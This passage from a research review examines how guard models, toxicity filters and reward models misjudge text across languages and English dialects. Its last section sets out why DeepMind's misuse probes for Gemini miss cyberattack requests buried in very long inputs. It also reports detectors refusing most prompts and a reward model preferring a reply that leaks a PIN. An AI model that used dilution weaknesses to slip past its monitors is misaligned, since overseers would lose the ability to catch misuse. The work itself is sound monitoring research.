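| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same messages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful messages a person flags and the share of harmless ones they leave alone. It can be compared with AUC because the two are equal for anyone who only answers yes or no:

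AUC = ½ [(1 − miss rate) + (1 − false-alarm rate)]

A yes-or-no answer is a score with two values. A hateful message outranks a harmless one if the person flags only the hateful one. If the person flags both or neither, the pair is a tie and counts as half. The formula follows from these rules.

The comparison favours the models because AUC measures how well they rank examples across all thresholds, while the annotators' scores reflect only their actual decisions. In English, PolyGuard's AUC is 0.87, but its error rates at the threshold used give a balanced accuracy of only 0.69.

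Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the annotators, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the annotators were easy to match because they labelled 55% of the harmless cases that resemble hateful ones as hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 0.85 against the annotators' 0.90. The annotators' scores are unusually high in English because the English suite kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the official label. Without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fell short.

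Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems classify messages largely by their wording rather than by what the messages do. The evidence is good for the word list, which caught implicit hate mostly through words like "gay" and "black" that also caused its false alarms. The evidence is weaker for the guard models, because a model would also fail the test if it barely understood Hindi written in Latin letters.

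### Two languages that larger models left behind

In nine of the languages, the larger guard models did much better than the small one, with an average AUC of 0.81 for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, compared with 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic, the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters) it stayed at 0.54. The AUC gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 in the small model to 0.29 in the large Qwen3Guard and 0.33 in PolyGuard.

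Script probably explains much of the problem in Hindi. PolyGuard was trained on Hindi, but mostly on machine translations, which are normally in the Devanagari script. The toxicity classifier did better on romanised Hindi, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.54 for the guard models. That was the classifier's best result in any language, but it is still poor.

The failure in Arabic is harder to explain, because the test used Arabic's normal script and the amount of safety data can't explain it either. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, compared with 3.0% for German. Dutch makes up so little of it that the report doesn't list it separately, yet the large Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.84 in Dutch.

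The Arabic cases are difficult for these models but not unusually difficult for people. The suites contain similar types of case in each language, not translations of the same sentences, so the Arabic messages could have been harder overall. However, native annotators scored about the same in Arabic (0.86) as in Mandarin (0.85), and the large Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.80 in Mandarin.

The RTP-LX results suggest that strict mode would reduce the misses in Arabic, but it can't fix a ranking that is close to chance, and it would cause many more false alarms. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 78 to 85% of harmless look-alikes in ten languages and 68% in Hindi when Sabadin and colleagues counted "controversial" as an alarm.

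### When a low false-alarm rate is misleading

A low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that a classifier treats a language's speakers well. Qwen3Guard-8B had its lowest false-alarm rate, 19.9%, in romanised Hindi, but it flagged only 22.9% of the implicit hate in Hindi, so a hateful message was hardly more likely to be flagged than a harmless one. In English, it flagged 26.2% of harmless messages and 91.4% of hateful ones.

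The word list is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched nothing in the romanised messages. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 0%, but it also missed all of the hateful messages.

The toxicity classifier shows how a fixed threshold can trade one kind of error for the other. The threshold was 0.5 in every case discussed here, but the typical score for harmless messages was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The false-alarm rate was 41.9% in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, while the miss rate was 54.3% in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. The AUC was poor in both languages (0.53 and 0.62), so most of the difference in error rates comes from where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Across all eleven languages, higher false-alarm rates tended to go with lower miss rates (rank correlation −0.73).

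PolyGuard seems to produce both too many false alarms and too many misses in Arabic. Its false-alarm rate there was 69.0%, the highest of any language, and its miss rate was 15.9%, the second highest. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as a case of both failures, but their statistics support only the finding about misses, because a difference in false alarms as large as PolyGuard's could easily arise by chance.

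### How chance produces a worst-served language

The gap between the highest and lowest error rates across languages is a natural measure of unequal treatment, but it is misleading when test sets are small. Sampling noise would usually produce a gap even if the classifier's true error rate were the same in every language.

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases per language. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest of ten random values is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the lowest, so the researcher should expect a gap of about 9 points even though the model treats all ten languages equally. In simulations, Sabadin and colleagues got 9.2 points:

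| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Adding languages widens the expected gap, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

Resampling the data many times, the usual way to get a confidence interval, doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so random differences push it upwards. In the simulations, the 95% intervals never contained the true gap when it was zero, and contained it only 64 to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

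Their remedy is a permutation test. A researcher randomly shuffles the results across all languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same, so any gap in the shuffled data is due to chance. Repeating this thousands of times gives the average gap to expect under equal treatment. The P value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

HateCheck generates many messages from each sentence template, and a model that fails on one message is likely to fail on others from the same template. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled whole templates between languages instead of individual messages. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the gap expected from shuffling was about 1.7 times what it would be if the messages were independent.

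| Gap between best and worst language | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, misses | 68.6 points | 23.5 points |
| The same without Hindi | 54.9 points | 20.1 points |
| PolyGuard, misses | 39.3 points | 12.7 points |
| The same without Hindi | 15.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, false alarms | 11.2 points | 11.6 points |
| PolyGuard, false alarms | 12.3 points | 12.6 points |

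There is strong evidence that these two models miss more harmful content in some languages than in others (all P values are 0.003 or lower). The differences in their false-alarm rates are no larger than expected by chance, so their low false-alarm rates in Hindi may partly be luck.

Researchers can plan to collect enough cases to detect higher error rates in one language. If the normal error rate is 10%, a test with about 200 independent cases per language has an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20%. Detecting an error rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language.

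### The same requests in another script

The study's main weakness is that it used guard models to detect hateful remarks, though their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The messages are also artificial, and none of the eleven languages is among those with the fewest resources.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin is the founder and chief executive of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. The researchers argue that systems should detect behaviour instead of vocabulary, an approach the company uses, but they didn't test whether this works better. They didn't test any Tuteliq product. They released their code and the result for every message, so others can check the figures.

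A study with real requests found similar problems. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested guard models on 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bangla. They presented each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each model passed as safe:

| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
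|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Every column uses the same prompts, so differences in content can't explain the results. Mixing languages made little difference, but changing the script roughly doubled the misses of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, even though IndicGuard's training data includes Bangla.

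The overall level of misses is less certain. The unsafe prompts include 314 that are merely offensive, and Kabir and colleagues say that a chatbot should give those a useful answer. A translation model also romanised the prompts, and people's own spelling is probably less regular. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts when they were in Latin letters, but there are no false-alarm rates for the guard models, so it may have flagged more prompts of every kind.

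### African languages

Guard models have even less training data in most African languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test dataset called GlobalLies. The team collected false claims that had circulated in eight regions, turned them into 440 requests for articles, and translated every request by hand into eight languages. They then swapped in names and places from 195 countries, which gave 669,280 prompts.

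Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the prompts in English, 50.3% in Urdu and only 9.1% in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. The rates are low in all languages partly because many false claims fit none of its harm categories, such as a false story about a fall in full-time jobs, which defames nobody. But the prompts were the same in each language, so this doesn't explain why it flagged far fewer in Igbo.

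Official language support doesn't explain the difference between Igbo and Urdu either. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard supports eight languages, and neither is among them. The dataset contains only harmful requests, so the higher rate in Urdu doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) also included harmless prompts in *AFRIGUARD*. They used a language model to invent situations set in particular African countries, and wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and annotators reviewed the translations into ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less on the African-language prompts. Random guessing would give about 50%, because half the prompts are safe by design. Llama Guard and WildGuard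 erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the other guard models erred mostly by flagging safe ones.

General-purpose models did better than guard models. AfriqueQwen3.5, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. This fits with *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which found that the rate of unsafe replies from the latest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chatbots differed by no more than about 1% between higher- and lower-resource languages.

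*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models apply rules written for a particular situation. The benchmark starts from English questions by 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should answer each question. Other language models then wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages.

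The researchers tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
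| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

The first three models do poorly even in English because they apply their own fixed categories, while the gpt-oss models can follow rules the operator supplies. PolyGuard looks stable across languages, but its scores are too low for that to count in its favor. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 67% if half of them break a rule, as the design implies.

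Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points when the rules were also translated. An operator can avoid much of that loss by leaving the rules in English. Some of the loss may come from poor translations, since native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

When everything was translated, error rates were highest in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%), which have the smallest test sets, with 39 and 74 cases. The rate was much lower in Swahili (24%), which has the largest, with 435. The ranking of languages is uncertain because chance, which the permutation test addresses, could account for part of the 20-point gap between Nyanja and Swahili.

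### Training on the missing languages

Small models trained on the right kind of text can do well. Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier with 237 million parameters on all three written forms of Bangla, and it let through at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form. However, 576 of the 698 safe prompts in the test came from product reviews that the researchers had rewritten as customer complaints, and the training data has the same source. The classifier could therefore have learned a spurious cue, that complaints about purchases are safe. The test gives little evidence of how often the classifier would flag a harmless question on a dangerous subject.

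Azime and colleagues trained a model of similar size on English and African-language data, and it performed about as well as some guard models 30 times larger. Its training and test prompts come from the same process, so it too may do worse on prompts written by real users.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI, describes a guard model whose training data is designed to remove two spurious cues. For each type of harmful request, the data includes a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary. The safe and unsafe examples are also balanced across 46 languages, so that the model can't learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of danger. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven prompt-safety benchmarks, more than any other open guard model in the comparison. The Qwen Team used the same seven benchmarks to measure performance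 in English, so the score can't show whether the balancing helps in other languages.

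## Harm detectors and dialects of English

Harm detectors can also treat groups differently within a single language. Much of the research concerns African American English, a variety common among Black Americans that has its own consistent grammar. For example, its speakers can leave out "is" ("he at home") and use "be" for habits ("he be driving").

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They then ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets, whose dialect a separate model had estimated from vocabulary and location. The classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in the English typical of white users. Among tweets from people who had stated their race, the classifiers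 labelled those by Black authors this way about 1.5 times as often as those by white authors.

The table shows errors on held-out tweets from the two labelled collections:

| Collection | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | African American | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
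| 100,000 tweets | African American | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

In both collections, the classifier raised more false alarms and missed fewer real cases on African American English, as if it applied a lower threshold to that dialect. Accuracy hides this pattern in the smaller collection because it was higher for African American English tweets. The figures imply that annotators had labelled at least 87% of those test tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly all of them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same direction of bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

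### How the bias gets into a detector

Pretraining data for language models contains little African American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open pretraining collections and found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, excluding one collection restricted to educational text. These estimates are rough, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the sampled documents the search had flagged. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

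Developers also filter web text for quality and toxicity before training on it. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. Much of the text that remains represents the dialect poorly. In one widely used collection, annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect.

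Deas and colleagues did not train detectors on these collections, so their study doesn't show that scarce text causes false alarms. The 2019 classifiers learned mainly from labelled tweets, which suggests that labels alone can cause them. In those tweets, the estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other.

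Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect contributed by having new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second was also told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

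Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' attitudes. According to Sabadin and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The paper also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, and found that its scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of annotators high on the scale better than those of other annotators.

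Better labels might not solve the problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that dialect can become a spurious cue for abuse even with perfect annotations. The smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate-speech database, which can easily over-represent one dialect among the abusive tweets.

### DIA-HARM: disinformation in 50 dialects

Newer work covers many more dialects. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) rewrote nine test sets of true and false claims with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies 189 grammatical rules. It chooses rules by how common each feature is in a dialect. For example, it turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces" for African American English, and "we need to do this" into "we are needing to do this" for other varieties. After automatic quality checks, the dataset had 194,960 samples in 50 dialects,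 from Scottish to Singaporean English.

The study covered 16 detectors. Ten were fine-tuned on disinformation data, including seven transformer models such as BERT and three older kinds of network. The other six were language models used zero-shot. Scores are F1 averaged over the true and false classes.

Nine of the ten fine-tuned detectors lost 1.4 to 3.6 points after the rewriting on claims that people had originally written in Standard English, but almost nothing on claims originally written by AI. The tenth detector, CT-BERT, gained 11.4 points on the human-written claims, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on tweets about COVID-19. Five quite different transformers all lost exactly 1.5 points, so the loss may come partly from a limited set of rewritten claims that became hard for every model.

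Zero-shot models lost up to 27 points, and the best of them, Mistral-7B, reached an average F1 of only 78.3% on dialect text. These results are hard to interpret because the paper also reports that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect, which would limit its average F1 to about 51%. Some models declined to answer up to 98% of the time, and the paper may count these refusals differently in the two figures.

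Training on dialect text helped some detectors and harmed others:

| Detector | Trained on Standard English | Trained on dialects | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.3% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| mDeBERTa | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| XLM-R | 83.3% | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| dEFEND (older network) | 94.8% | 88.6% | 87.5% |

Lucas and colleagues recommend multilingual models because mDeBERTa averaged 97.2% across all 2,450 ways of training on one dialect and testing on another. But XLM-R, which is also multilingual, averaged 39.8% on the same test, so multilingual pretraining alone can't explain mDeBERTa's score.

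The training data also changed the kind of error. Detectors trained on Standard English missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects, by 1.4 points on average. For detectors trained on dialect data, the false-alarm rate rose in 43 dialects, by 4.7 points on average, and for those trained on both, it rose in all 50, by 11.3 points. Much of that last rise came from dEFEND, an older network. Adjusting the threshold slightly would not remove most of these false alarms, because 81.4% of those caused by dialect had a confidence above 0.95.

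### Rewritten text and real speakers

Rewriting a claim in another dialect keeps its topic, author and truth the same, so a change in the verdict must come from the wording. Comparing tweets by different people doesn't control for these factors. However, the rewriting rules change only grammar, while real speakers also differ in vocabulary, spelling and subject. The rewriting program can also produce text that nobody would write, such as "our democracys are".

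Lucas and colleagues call the losses they measured a lower bound, reasoning that real dialect differs from Standard English in more ways than artificial dialect does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which built a test set from 17,479 real tweets, also argues that testing with artificial dialect underestimates the effect. But Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* that an earlier rule-based program by the same research group often produces incoherent text. A detector might be reacting to that incoherence, which would make the measured losses too large.

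Research on reward models gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to be helpful and safe. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, before and after using a rule-based method to rewrite the prompts and replies in African American English. After the rewriting, the models gave the better reply the higher score 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN, but it reversed that ranking after the rewriting.

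All 17 models also gave the rewritten replies lower scores than the originals, usually by a wide margin. A second test used 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, paired with versions that people had put into Standard English. Six models scored the Standard English versions higher, nine scored the African American English texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. The texts were social media posts and transcribed speech without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so the second test doesn't prove that the first result is an artefact. It does show that a large penalty on rewritten text may shrink or reverse on text by real speakers. Nobody has run the equivalent check for disinformation, because no collection of false claims by native writers of these dialects exists.

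### Filters for image generators

Language models can rewrite text more freely than rules can. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 put 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators into five dialects, which gave 23,080 pairs of a dialect prompt and its Standard English original. They ran these through three filters that read the prompt before any image exists. NSFW-T is a small open classifier. LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concepts, and the third filter is OpenAI's Moderation API. The table gives the share of prompts that each one flagged:

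| Filter | Prompts | Standard | African American | Chicano | Singaporean | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T | Toxic | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard | Toxic | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
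| OpenAI | Harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Toxic | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the originals. In African American English, its false alarms rose by 17 points and its detections by 16, which fits a general rise in scores. In Chicano English, false alarms rose by 28 points and detections by only 5, so the filter became worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

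LatentGuard caught 52% of toxic prompts in dialect instead of 37%, with about four points more false alarms. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to flag toxic prompts, so the higher catch rate is an improvement. OpenAI's filter, by contrast, missed slightly more toxic prompts in every dialect.

To test whether any unfamiliar text would have these effects, the researchers added random typos to the original prompts until their CLIP embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. Typos changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its response to Chicano English. The evidence for a dialect-specific effect is weaker for the other filters. Typos raised LatentGuard's false-alarm rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, and they account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points by which OpenAI's detection rate fell in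 Jamaican English.

The rewriting may also have changed more than the dialect. A prompt for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 on NSFW-T in Standard English and 0.69 in the African American version, which describes the bed as "all messed up". Another rewrite changed a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" to a "sick jump trick". No native speakers checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some may reproduce stereotypes.

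To see whether training data could cause the gap, they fine-tuned NSFW-T's underlying model on their own prompts, with different shares of dialect. They repeated each run ten times and divided the test prompts into 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and toxicity:

| Share of Standard English in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false alarms |
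|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.0% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 16.7% (all six varieties equal) | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

Training on a balanced dataset removed the gap, and including just 1% dialect text, about 40 prompts, nearly removed it. When dialect made up 0.5%, drawing equally from every group in each training step raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.8%. Group DRO, a method that also concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached 91.5%. Standard deviations between runs were 17 to 20 points, so none of these differences is reliable.

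The remedy would probably be harder in practice than it looks here. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The toxic prompts came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of photo captions. The model could therefore have learned to recognize the source, which would be consistent with its accuracy of close to 100%.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some words insult a group when outsiders use them but express affection or pride among its members. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested detectors on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people, women or gay men. At least five members of the targeted group had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The detectors were four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's), four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o,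 and Perspective API.

Across all three slurs, the models' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above 0, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, and nearly every derogatory one. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have given 59% accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model exceeded that, and only when the prompt defined the two kinds of use.

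Definitions did not help every model, and they made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with an added sentence stating that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its average harm score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change could let more real abuse through.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the detectors. Annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the detectors received that information only in the prompt with definitions, and Llama Guard and WildGuard never received it. WildGuard, like the guard models tested on HateCheck, was used outside its intended purpose. With 100 posts per slur, small differences between models mean little. The audit included none of the leading models of late 2026.

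### Bias or real ambiguity

One objection to this research is that people disagree about what is offensive, as with reclaimed slurs. A gap between dialects may therefore reflect ambiguous text or differences in what people write, rather than a fault in the detector.

This objection applies to the original study's comparison across 56 million tweets, which assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. Sap and colleagues say that testing this assumption would require deep knowledge of each community's norms. Their crowdworkers also agreed only moderately on whether a tweet could offend anyone (kappa 0.48), and less on whether it offended them personally (0.30). Native speakers can disagree even more. The three who annotated texts for Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62), but hardly at all on whether a language model ought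 to produce such text (0.19).

Random disagreement between annotators would not, however, produce errors that favour one group. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the same tweets in African American English as more offensive, and annotators who were told the dialect rated them as less offensive. If the original annotators called too many harmless tweets offensive, the 46.3% false-alarm rate is probably too low, because it counts the classifier as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

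Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for false alarms on plainly harmless text. A request for a picture of an unmade bed is harmless in any dialect, even if the rewritten wording is clumsy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) reports similar false alarms by guard models on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences in the study's sample. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general.

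The objection is strongest for slurs, because a post often doesn't reveal whether its author belongs to the targeted group. Neither changing the threshold nor training further on the same text can supply that information. Chance and Chang suggest sending such posts to human reviewers and automating decisions only for categories of harm that don't depend on who is speaking.

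## Misuse probes for Gemini: from short prompts to very long ones

A monitor may also receive inputs that differ from its training data mainly in length. Gemini, Google's family of language models, accepts about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, enough for several novels or a large codebase. Training a monitor on inputs that long is expensive, so developers would prefer to train it on short ones.

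In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether that works. They trained activation probes to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect at any length because they resemble questions from security staff defending a system and, to some extent, ordinary coding questions. On very long inputs, the standard probe designs missed nearly all of them.

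### How a probe scores a prompt

As Gemini processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token. The DeepMind probes read these lists from a single layer, halfway through the model. Let x_j be the list for token j, and n the number of tokens. The simplest probe multiplies each list by learned weights w, which gives the token a score, and takes the mean:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

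This mean is the prompt's score. The team estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model.

More elaborate probes first pass each x_j through a small neural network, whose output is y_j, and then combine the tokens by a method other than a plain mean. The training set had 3,175 examples, none very long: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 harmful conversations with several turns. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

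### Why averaging fails on long documents

A made-up example shows the problem with a mean. Suppose that every token in a passage about an attack scores 4, every other token scores −2, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token prompt with 60 tokens about the attack averages 1.6, so the probe raises an alarm. If the same 60 tokens are in a document of 900,000 tokens, the average is

(60 × 4 + 899,940 × (−2)) / 900,000 = −1.9996

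Without the passage, it would be −2. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help in practice, because harmless documents are bound to differ from one another by more than 0.0004.

An attention probe replaces the mean with a weighted average, in which the weights depend on the tokens themselves:

f = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

Here v determines each token's score, and q determines its weight in the average. The real probes add up several such averages, called heads, each with its own q and v. Suppose each token about the attack gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The passage then has over 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but about 1% in the long document, where the score is −1.94. To trigger an alarm there, each token about the attack would need about 7,500 times the weight of an ordinary one.

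Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because the highest token score is 4 regardless of the document's length. But a single harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a harmless document of 900,000 tokens.

There are compromises between a mean and a maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already worked on cheap probes at Anthropic, and the DeepMind paper credits them with one such compromise, a moving average. With s_j as the score of token j, the probe computes a_j = ½ s_j + ½ a_(j−1) and takes the highest a_j. The design that the DeepMind team eventually selected, the maximum of rolling means, computes an average for every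 run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

f = max_t [ Σ_(j=t−9..t) α_j v_j / Σ_(j=t−9..t) α_j ]

where v_j is the token's score and α_j its attention weight. An earlier version by McKenzie and colleagues used plain means within the windows.

The table applies all five methods to the example. For simplicity, it treats the 60 tokens as one continuous passage and uses equal weights within the ten-token windows.

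| Method | Short prompt with the passage | Long document with the passage | Long harmless document with one stray token scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | −1.94 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of moving average | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4 | 4 | −1.4 |

Only the last method classifies all three cases correctly, because it needs several suspicious tokens close together to flag a prompt. The real probe is less protected against stray tokens, because one with a large attention weight can dominate its window.

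### Choosing the threshold

The DeepMind team chose the threshold that minimized a weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Each e_i is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. The team wanted the probe to flag almost no ordinary requests but could accept some false alarms on harmless questions that look like attacks.

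Validation used only two of these rates, both on short inputs, so the formula reduces to (50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55. A drop of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate therefore offsets a rise of up to ten points in the miss rate. The validation data had no long inputs, so this procedure couldn't reveal that a probe failed on them.

### Results on short and long inputs

The table shows how the five kinds of probe performed on new test data. Here, "harmless" means ordinary requests, not questions about security. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

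| Probe | Misses, short | Misses, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
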